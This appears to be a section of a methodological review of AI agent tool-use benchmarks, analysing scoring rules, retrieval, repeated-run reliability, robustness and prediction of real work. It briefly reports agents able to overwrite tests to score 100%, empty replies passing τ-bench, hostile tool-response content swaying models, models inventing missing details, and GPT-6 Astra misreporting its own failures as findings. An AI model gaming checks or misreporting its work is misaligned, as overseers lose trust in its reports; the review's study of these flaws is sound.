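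The higher pass rate with retrieval may instead come from the pass rule. Irrelevant tools can raise the score by making requests look unsolvable, as the 99.0% pass rate with randomly chosen tools showed. A small effect of this kind would be enough here. Suppose the judge labels 50% of requests unsolvable with the labelled tools, and the agent solves 33% of the rest. The pass rate is 66.5%. If retrieval raises the unsolvable share to 56% and the agent solves only 26% of the rest, the pass rate is 67.4%. The score has risen by about a point, but the share of all requests that the agent solved has fallen from 16.5% to 11.4%.

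Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with their solved-only formula, which gives no credit for unsolvable requests. The labelled tools then came out ahead:

| Agent, with tree search | Scoring | Labelled tools | Retrieved tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | ToolBench's rules (Qin and colleagues) | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| ToolLLaMA | Solved-only formula (Du and colleagues) | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4 | Solved-only formula (Du and colleagues) | 38.9% | 31.8% |

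The change of formula may explain part of the reversal, but this is an inference, because the judge, the requests, the state of the services and the limit on calls also differed. Du and colleagues' filter on the requests could have affected the comparison in either direction. It kept requests that any API in the pool could solve, which favours searching the whole pool, but it removed requests that named a specific API, which are the easiest for a retriever. Scoring the same attempts with both formulas would show how much the formula matters.

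ToolLLaMA's 2.7-point gap is also not much larger than its standard error, which is about 2.4 points if the two scores are independent. GPT-4's gap of 7.1 points is better established, and nearly all of it comes from requests that need several tools:

| Requests | Number | Solved by GPT-4 with labelled tools | Solved by GPT-4 with retrieved tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-tool (I1) | 389 | 180 | 183 |
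| Multi-tool (I2 and I3) | 243 | 87 | 50 |

These counts follow from the percentages Du and colleagues report for each test set. Retrieval did not reduce GPT-4's successes on single-tool requests, as in the 2023 result, but it reduced them by more than two-fifths on multi-tool requests. This makes sense if a retriever can easily find one suitable package but often misses one of several. A list of only five APIs leaves little room for a request that draws on four or five packages.

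The retriever mattered more than the setting. ToolLLaMA solved only 8.5% of the requests when a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model replaced ToolLLM's trained retriever.

Du and colleagues' own agent, AnyTool, solved 58.2% of tasks with open retrieval, well above GPT-4's 38.9% with the labelled tools. AnyTool could retry after a failure and the other agent couldn't, so this doesn't show that searching is better than having the right tools. As described earlier, AnyTool's advantage on multi-tool requests disappeared without retries. On average, it made 43 requests to OpenAI's models and used about 135,000 tokens per task.

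Another of their experiments tests the idea of substitutes, although they ran it for a different reason. They let AnyTool search only a random part of the pool:

| Requests solved | 1,000 APIs | 5,000 APIs | 10,000 APIs | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2-Inst. | 18.6% | 26.3% | 38.1% | 58.9% |
| I3-Inst. | 7.9% | 23.7% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Du and colleagues conclude that a larger pool helps because it is more likely to contain relevant APIs. More surprisingly, AnyTool still solved 18.6% of the I2-Inst. requests with the smallest pool, 1,000 random APIs. If a request needs two particular APIs, that pool will contain both only about 0.4% of the time. Either many requests can be solved with other APIs, as Qin and colleagues suggest, or GPT-4 as the judge accepted answers that didn't depend on the right tools. Reading the 20 solved attempts would show which explanation is right.

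### API-Bank's three levels

API-Bank seems to offer a direct comparison, since its Call level describes the tools in the prompt and its two upper levels require a search. Li and colleagues report these scores for 2023 models:

| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call | Plan+Retrieve+Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.66% | 37.04% | 70.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.40% | 38.52% | 22.00% |
| Lynx | 49.87% | 30.37% | 20.00% |

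GPT-4 scored highest on the level where it had to both search for tools and plan, which is inconsistent with a simple rule that searching lowers accuracy. The two upper levels use the same search tool, so retrieval can't explain the 33-point gap between them.

The hardest level has only 50 dialogues, and GPT-4's 70.00% is consistent with success on 35 of them. The standard error is about 6.5 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The 6-point difference from the Call level's 63.66% is well within sampling error. The 33-point gap between the two upper levels is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

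The levels may also count different things, since the top level's scores are probably shares of dialogues and the others shares of calls. If a dialogue counts as correct only when all its calls are, the same ability gives a lower score at the top level. GPT-3.5 got 38.52% of calls right at the middle level. If it were equally accurate at the top level, and each dialogue needed two independent calls, it would complete about 15% of the dialogues. It scored 22%, so the drop from the middle level may come entirely from the change of unit. GPT-4's score rises at the top level, which is harder to explain, although the worked example in that level's prompt may have helped.

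Scores fall from Call to Retrieve+Call by 27 points for GPT-4 and 21 for GPT-3.5. This is better evidence that retrieval lowers performance, because both scores seem to count calls. But the two levels use different dialogues, and the search tool returns only the best match, which makes a miss more likely than with a list of five. Li and colleagues could have isolated the effect of retrieval by rerunning the Retrieve+Call dialogues with the right tools described in the prompt.

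### Large pools of MCP tools

Newer tests often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible agent connect to a tool provider's server. Because providers publish these servers for anyone to use, an agent can have access to far more tools than its prompt can hold. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a test with more than 18,000 tools. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports 288 tokens per description for its own MCP tools. At that length, 18,000 descriptions would take up about 5 million tokens.

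The agent in TheMCPCompany starts with one function that searches the pool and another that calls any tool the search returns. It can search again at every step, so it can recover from a poor first query. ToolRet doesn't test this kind of search, which Shi and colleagues list as future work. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also has agents find and combine tools from a large collection, in 95 everyday tasks. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so only large differences between agents would be clear.

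A benchmark can draw on a large marketplace without testing retrieval from a large pool. Fan and colleagues started from a collection of over 4,000 MCP servers, but their 1,509 test requests use only 87 tools. The descriptions of all 87 tools total about 25,000 tokens, which fits in a current model's prompt.

Their finance results show that finding the right tool is not enough for a request to pass. That category has 90 requests and a single tool, so a better retriever could hardly have helped. The five models tested wrote calls that matched the reference 72% to 75% of the time, but only 23% to 29% of the requests passed when the calls were run. Fan and colleagues identify the reliability of the services as one of the main influences on this pass rate.

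They also observe that models reach the same result through different valid sequences of calls. To plan a journey, some models pass two addresses directly to a route planner, while others look up the coordinates of each address first. A larger pool of tools allows more of these alternatives, which makes scoring against one reference path less fair.

### A fair comparison

To find out what open retrieval costs, a team would run one model on one set of requests and change only the list of tools. Two lists would give the total cost but not the reasons for it. Four would separate missed tools, distraction and substitutes:

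| List | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Labelled | Only the labelled tools |
| Padded | The labelled tools, plus similar tools that reviewers have confirmed can't help |
| Retrieved | Whatever the search returns |
| Completed | Whatever the search returns, plus any labelled tools it missed |

The difference in performance between the labelled and padded lists measures the effect of distraction, and the difference between the completed and retrieved lists measures the effect of missed tools. If a model does better with the completed list than with a padded list of the same length, the search has probably found useful substitutes. None of the comparisons described above used all four lists.

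The budget has to be the same for every list, including the limit on each response, which had a large effect in ToolBottleneckBench. Searches should count towards the budget. Otherwise an agent that searches 40 times gets more computation, as AnyTool did, than one that is given its tools at the start.

The same judge should grade every attempt by its answer and end state and ignore the labels, so that substitute tools earn full credit. People should decide in advance which requests are solvable, based on the whole pool of tools, because the judge's decision can depend on the list of tools it sees. Every solvable request then stays in the denominator, and a request fails if the search never finds a tool for it.

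Finally, the results should show how many requests succeeded only with labelled tools and how many only with retrieved ones. GPT-4 solved 34 more of the 632 requests with labelled tools than with retrieved ones, a difference of 5.4 percentage points when every request counts equally. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points. If, for example, 80 requests succeeded only with labelled tools and 46 only with retrieved ones, the standard error would be 1.8 points. The team could then read those 126 requests to see whether a missed tool, a distracting one or a substitute had changed the outcome.

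## Repeated runs and disturbed conditions

An agent can solve a request once and fail it the next time, even if the tools, the judge and the wording stay the same. Most of the scores discussed so far come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show how much worse an agent does when a tool's documentation is incomplete, a request leaves out information or a call fails.

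### Two agents that both score 60%

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks. Pass@k comes from programming tests, where automatic checks can identify the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent usually gets only one chance with each customer.

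Suppose a steady agent always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four, while an erratic agent has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on every run.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate on a single run | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |

A single run estimates the share of attempts that succeed. A company that tries 1,000 similar requests once each can expect about 600 successes from either agent. The single run doesn't show whether a failed request is worth retrying, or whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow. A second run would start to distinguish the agents, because the steady agent would repeat all ten of its results and the erratic agent would repeat about five (0.6² + 0.4² = 52%).

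Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same comparison and consider the steady agent far more manageable, because developers can find the tasks it fails and put safeguards around them. But the erratic agent can be more useful when results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, because it can solve almost every task within three tries.

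To estimate the two measures, a team runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are:

- pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For a task with six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or 35.7%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate gives 42.2%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. Pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures, any three of the eight runs include a success.

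### GPT-4o in customer service

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent has to follow the company's policy. The benchmark checks the end state and whether the agent told the customer the required facts. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

GPT-4o's pass^8 would be about 2% (0.612⁸) if every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, and 61.2% if it always failed the same tasks and always solved the rest. Its actual score fell between these values, so it solved some tasks dependably and others only sometimes.

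The simulated customer words things differently each time, so pass^k on τ-bench measures consistency across different conversations about the same problem. This is close to what a business needs to know, but part of the variation comes from the customer model. Faulty tasks also affect pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. If a task's recorded answer is wrong, a correct solution fails every time, and the agent looks unable to do something it can do.

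### Recent models on E-Bench

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, tested more recent models in July 2026. The benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Like RideWay, it runs each task three times. An attempt passes only if the agent makes exactly the right changes to the database. Eleven models attempted all the tasks. A twelfth, Muse-Spark-1.1, has results for only 265, because its content filter blocked some of the others. These are six of the eleven:

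| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap between pass@3 and pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 25.4 points |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 33.5 points |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 28.2 points |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 74.3% | 26.6% | 47.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 36.2 points |

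The percentages for Kimi-K3 imply that it solved 190 tasks on all three attempts, 52 on two, 41 on one and 40 on none. The 93 tasks with mixed results account for the 28.8-point gap. Errors in the benchmark's recorded answers are unlikely to explain these 93, since the agent matched the recorded answer at least once on each, but they could explain some of the 40 tasks it never solved.

Opus-4.8 has a higher average than Grok-4.5 but a lower pass^3. The difference in pass^3 is only five tasks, so it doesn't establish that Grok-4.5 is more dependable. Hy3's results are clearer, since it solved almost three-quarters of the tasks at least once but little more than a quarter every time.

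Exact grading makes consistency hard on long tasks. The average task changes about 25 database rows, and an agent that got each row right independently 98% of the time would pass only 60% of such tasks. In one failed attempt, Hy3 had to mark a game player's friend as a favourite, but it marked the player as the friend's favourite instead. It later added the correct mark but left the wrong one in place, and this single extra change failed the attempt.

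The models were more consistent when they could write programs that call the tools. On the 265 tasks with complete results for all twelve models, Opus-4.8's pass^3 rose from 52.5% to 66.0%, and the gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 shrank from 32.4 points to 23.8. A program can go through a long list the same way every time, while a model making the calls one by one may miss an item. The full results are less suitable for this comparison because nine models' scores with programs are consistent with a total of 284 tasks rather than 323.

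### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

Pass^k covers only one part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and proposed twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when calls fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
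- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident in its successes than in its failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on the 26 remaining airline tasks of τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA. GAIA tests general assistants that browse the web and work with files. They conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over this period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to the team's results website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them.

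Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because of how the reliability score is calculated. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness was already high, at 0.84 to 0.99, so it had little room to rise. Predictability varied far more, from 0.43 to 0.84, but the version in the average depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

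The separate measures are more informative. The outcome-consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because it fails consistently. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, so even they have mixed results on a fair number of tasks. An earlier version of the formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so the outcome-consistency scores in the first preprint are too low.

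Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. The one in the example would score 0.04 (0.2²) with unlimited runs, but about 0.23 on average with five, because on some tasks nearly all the runs would have the same result by chance.

Agents became better at stating how likely they were to be right overall, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Almost all coped well when the researchers made tool calls fail at random 20% of the time, and eight of the 15 lost no accuracy. Rewording the request reduced accuracy more, and agents kept between 76% and 96% of it. The tool failures were fairly mild, so the results don't show how agents would cope with a long outage.

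Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from this level and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using an agent to brainstorm, for instance, wants different ideas each time.

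### Incomplete documentation

To measure the effect of a disturbance, a researcher has to compare the same tasks with and without it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, did this with ToolBench. They removed tools that no longer worked, kept 212 requests for which every tool did, and had GPT-4 write complete documentation. They then deleted parts of it and tested nine models:

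| Model | Complete | No parameter descriptions | No descriptions of what the API does | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 48.7% | 52.9% | 45.6% |

All nine models did worse without any descriptions, by 4.9 points on average. With 212 requests, a single score has a standard error of about three points, so most of the individual differences are weak evidence. The losses are small, probably because a model can infer a lot from names alone. It can guess what a weather tool with a parameter called "city" does, but it may not guess that a date has to be in a particular format. This would also explain why removing the parameter descriptions lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.9 for removing the descriptions of what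 each API does.

Xiong and colleagues used ToolBench's official scoring scripts, so the agent may not have solved every request they counted as a success. In a separate test, they found that hostile content in tool responses could influence every model they tried.

### Missing details and missing tools

Sometimes an agent can't complete a request as it stands and should ask a question or say what is missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* tests this with FAIL-TaLMs, a set of 1,749 requests for 906 free online tools. About a third of the requests leave out a necessary detail, such as the city in "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?". For another third, the researchers removed a necessary tool.

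They counted how many requests each model solved. They also asked each model directly whether it had the information or tools it needed, and counted "no" and "I don't know" as noticing the problem:

| Model | Solved, nothing missing | Solved, detail missing | Solved, tool missing | Noticed missing detail | Noticed missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 25% | 42% | 70% |
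| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 28% | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen 72B | 54% | 40% | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 405B | 53% | 25% | 24% | 11% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better than GPT-4o at noticing that something was missing, but it solved slightly fewer requests. A ranking by pass rate would put GPT-4o first, although many developers would prefer an agent that recognises when it can't do what the user wants. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

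A pass on an incomplete request can even be a bad sign. In 33% of the requests with a missing detail, GPT-4o stated that it had enough information and then passed. It may have filled in the missing detail with a guess, or the judge may have accepted an answer based on an assumption. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes another study in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail instead of requesting it.

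Many of GPT-4o's passes with a missing tool probably reflect what it could do by itself. It solved 44% of requests when the missing tool did something a person could easily do, such as simple arithmetic or telling a joke, but only 11% when it didn't. With no tools at all, it solved 29% of the complete requests, about the same as its 28% when one necessary tool was missing.

Letting the models ask a person for help raised their pass rates when a detail was missing, but made little difference when a tool was missing, even if the person could have done what the tool does.

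A model that correctly answers questions about missing tools and information might not point out that something is missing unless asked, and users rarely ask an agent whether it has the right tools.

### How one wrong call affects the next

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues cut recorded attempts short, added a wrong call, and let the agent continue. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the share of requests completed:

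| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameter | Wrong parameter name | Wrong parameter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

GPT-4o usually recovered from all four types of mistake. For the other three models, a wrong value did the most damage, probably because it is the hardest to notice. A call with a misspelled parameter name tends to return an error, but a call for the weather in the wrong city returns a normal forecast.

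Noorain and colleagues measured how such damage builds up in longer chains. In their August 2026 study, each call returns a number, and the model has to choose the next tool according to whether that number is odd or even. One wrong choice therefore changes every correct call after it. From the accuracies with a correct history and with the model's own calls, they calculated:

loss from earlier mistakes = 1 − accuracy on its own history / accuracy on a correct history

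| Calls in the chain | Llama 3.1 8B, correct history | Llama 3.1 8B, own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

Longer chains lowered accuracy somewhat even with a correct history, but most of the decline came from the model's earlier mistakes. The scoring method accounts for part of the decline from earlier mistakes, because it marks every call after a mistake as wrong (see the section on API-Bank).

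Three of the five models made few or no mistakes on these tasks, so they had little to lose. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls. Llama 3.3 70B seemed unaffected in chains of four calls, but only because six of its seven errors came on the last call, when there were no later calls to affect. In chains of six, it lost 19%. Tests with short chains can therefore understate how vulnerable an agent is.

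If mistakes are independent and an agent can't recover from them, the chance of getting a whole chain of calls right is the accuracy per call raised to the power of the number of calls. At 99% accuracy per call, an agent completes about 94% of six-call chains and 74% of thirty-call chains. A small difference in accuracy per call between two agents can therefore become a large difference in completion rate on long tasks, unless the agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

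### Long tasks and fixed limits

Performance doesn't always decline in this way. In ToolBottleneckBench, released in October 2026, Xu and colleagues kept the question and the facts the same but placed more records between the agent and the answer, each pointing only to the next. The success rates, averaged over 20 configurations of models and programs, were:

| Calls required | Success rate |
|---|---|
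| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
| 30 | 0.0% |

If every call carried the same independent risk of failure, a success rate of 91.2% with two calls would imply about 52% with 14. The agents did much better than that, probably because following a pointer is easy. The success rate collapsed at 30 calls because the program allowed each attempt only 128,000 tokens. Of the 80 attempts, 69 went over this budget, and none of those 69 got past 23 calls.

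In a related test, Xu and colleagues had an ordinary program follow the pointers and left the rest to the model. This raised the success rate by 96.6 points and cut average tokens per attempt from about 130,000 to 21,000. A developer who saw only the 0% might look for a better model when a larger budget or a simple program might be enough.

Limits of this kind ended 91.5% of failed attempts in the benchmark, including those that the program stopped early because success had become impossible. Only 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion. The grader's labels could also mislead. It recorded 849 failures as problems with choosing a tool, but the agent had made no call in any of them, and in 838 the program had cut off the agent's response for length.

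Two other disturbances had small effects on average, unlike the longer tool lists described earlier. Requiring more steps and more evidence changed the average success rate by less than a point, but one configuration's rate fell by 30.6 points and another's rose by 34.7. Returning the same data in a more compact format lowered the average success rate by 3.7 points.

When Xu and colleagues repeated some tasks without changing anything, the results differed 12.1% of the time. A disturbance that appears to change the results of one task in ten may therefore have had no effect. To tell the difference, researchers need repeated runs both with and without the disturbance, or enough tasks for the random changes to average out.

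### Why ToolBench's broken tools are not a robustness test

ToolBench introduces several of these disturbances by accident. Closed services act as missing tools, and lost connections make calls fail. Some services have changed their parameters, so their documentation is out of date. Some requests omit a necessary phone number or contain an invented address. An agent that copes with these problems has a useful skill, but its pass rate is not necessarily evidence of robustness.

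The pass rate doesn't show how robust an agent is to tool faults, because there is no fault-free score to compare it with. An agent that solves 40% of the requests despite the faults might also solve 40% with every tool working, in which case the faults made no difference to its score. Another agent with the same score might solve 60% with every tool working, so the faults reduced its successes by a third. The second agent is more capable but less robust, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish it from the first.

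Different agents also encounter different faults. A service may fail on the day one agent runs and work when another does, and an agent that chooses a different tool may never call the broken one. Under ToolBench's rules, some attempts that try every tool and get nothing still pass, so a fault can raise the score as well as lower it. Xiong and colleagues avoided most of these problems by removing the broken tools before adding one known fault at a time.

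## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

Despite its flaws, a pass rate or call accuracy score is useful to a company choosing between two agents if the higher-scoring agent usually does better on the company's own requests. If it doesn't, fixing the scoring may not be enough, because the benchmark tasks may have too little in common with the company's work.

### What a test of prediction needs

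A direct test would score a group of agents on a benchmark, put the same agents to work, and compare the two rankings. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well rankings agree, takes every pair of agents and checks whether the pair comes in the same order both times:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

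To test whether benchmark scores predict performance at work, a company has to use the same version of each agent in both settings, including the program around the model. It also has to measure success at work independently of the benchmark's judge, for example by the share of requests that no employee had to redo. The company should assign requests to agents at random, because an agent that gets the difficult ones will look worse than it is.

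A handful of agents is too few to show whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work. With four agents, two unrelated rankings match exactly by chance one time in 24. With ten agents, a correlation of 0.6 between scores and outcomes is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. With 30 agents, the range is still about 0.3 to 0.8. Companies also tend to deploy only agents that tested well, which narrows the range of scores and makes any relationship harder to detect.

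The test also needs a control for general capability. Stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a tool-use score could track work outcomes only because both track general ability. Let *a* be the correlation between tool-use scores and work outcomes, *b* the correlation between tool-use scores and general capability, and *c* the correlation between general capability and work outcomes. The partial correlation measures what the tool-use score adds:

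partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* and *c* are both 0.8, the result is 0.06 / 0.36, or 0.17. A buyer who already knew the models' general capability would learn little more from a tool-use score, even though a correlation of 0.7 looks high.

None of the studies discussed above compares scores on ToolBench, API-Bank, BFCL or τ-bench with performance in real work. Most of them aimed to build or improve agents and benchmarks, so a search for studies of companies' deployments might still find such a comparison. The evidence below is indirect.

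### ToolBench and MCP-Universe

*ToolGate*, from January 2026, reports results for the same agents on ToolBench and on MCP-Universe, a newer benchmark that connects agents to live MCP servers. When the right answer changes over time, as with financial prices, MCP-Universe's graders look up the current value. The ToolGate method checks before each call whether the agent has the information the tool requires, and afterwards whether the result has the expected form. The paper compares it with single-line ReACT, DFSDT and three other search or planning methods, using four models.

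The six methods rank in the same order by pass rate in all three ToolBench groups with every model. They also rank in that order on MCP-Universe, apart from five ties, with every model in all three kinds of task tested. ToolBench's win rate matches this order less closely. On the I3 requests, it ranks ToolGate behind two other methods with both Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2.

The agreement between the rankings rests on few tasks. MCP-Universe has 45 navigation tasks, 33 repository management tasks and 40 financial analysis tasks. With Qwen-3-235B, the six methods solved between three and seven of the repository tasks, and methods next to each other in the ranking differed by at most one task. Chance would usually reverse a few differences this small, so the rankings agree more closely than one would expect from so little data.

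The agreement also weakens when both the model and the method change:

| Agent | ToolBench I1 | I2 | I3 | Navigation | Repositories | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B, ReACT | 50.5% | 53.5% | 46.0% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B, ToolChain\* | 65.0% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 18.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2, ReACT | 63.5% | 65.0% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2, ToolGate | 85.5% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 35.5% | 45.5% | 90.0% |

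Qwen with ToolChain\*, one of the search methods, beats GPT-5.2 with ReACT in all three ToolBench groups but loses to it on all three kinds of MCP-Universe task. The MCP-Universe gap is about seven tasks out of 118, so some of it may be due to chance.

The table suggests that the reversal occurred because the method mattered more on ToolBench, while the model mattered more on MCP-Universe. On ToolBench's I3 tasks, changing Qwen's method from ReACT to ToolChain\* added 32 points, while keeping ReACT and changing the model to GPT-5.2 added 12. On MCP-Universe's repository tasks, the same two changes added 9 and 15 points. If ToolGate's version of the pass rate still counts excusable failures as passes, thorough search would gain passes on ToolBench that it couldn't gain on MCP-Universe.

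A developer with a fixed model would therefore have picked the same method using either benchmark, but a buyer comparing complete agents might have picked a different agent using each. MCP-Universe is also a benchmark, so even perfect agreement between the two would not show that ToolBench predicts performance in real work.

### A general index and one organisation's work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with actual work, though not for tool-use scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

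Epoch had also published work scores for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). However, two models are far too few to estimate a correlation.

The 65% is the average share of an employee's grading criteria that the output met. Hong and colleagues stress that an output at 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An attempt with mistakes like these could still consist entirely of valid tool calls.

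An overall index can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. A narrower score might predict performance in a particular job better than a general one does, so Epoch's result isn't evidence against tool-use benchmarks, though it doesn't establish how well they would predict that performance.

Whether a benchmark score predicts performance may also depend on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but describes it as weak at software engineering. A company that mainly needs a model for software engineering might do better with a lower-ranked one.

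### What audits of agent benchmarks found

A score is unlikely to predict work well if it is wrong about the benchmark's own tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt only if it solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws of the first kind, and seven had flaws of the second. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the effects were large:

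| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes when the right outcome is no change | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (programming) | Tests vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

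On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returns only empty replies beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The empty-reply agent passed the 38% of tasks that ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because for these tasks the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed. This is an extreme case of a ranking error, since the higher-scoring agent can't help any customer.

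Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at tool-calling benchmarks in particular. The 92 wrong verdicts they found in 496 attempts (18.5%) were unevenly spread:

| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Attempts reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail tasks | Database check and checks on the reply | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
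| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 30.5% |

On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the grader gave 11 wrong verdicts, failing eight good attempts and passing three bad ones. These errors partly cancel, so the score was only about 4.5 points too low. In one wrongly failed attempt, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one wrongly passed attempt, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a person without returning either.

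LiveMCPBench scores were also hard to reproduce. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the benchmark's 95 tasks 23 times, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task independently had a 69.4% chance of success on each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The scores therefore varied about as much as they would if no task consistently passed or failed. Some of the variation came from the agent and some from the judge, which writes new grading criteria for each task on every run.

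Noise like this limits how well a score can predict anything. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents. On average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

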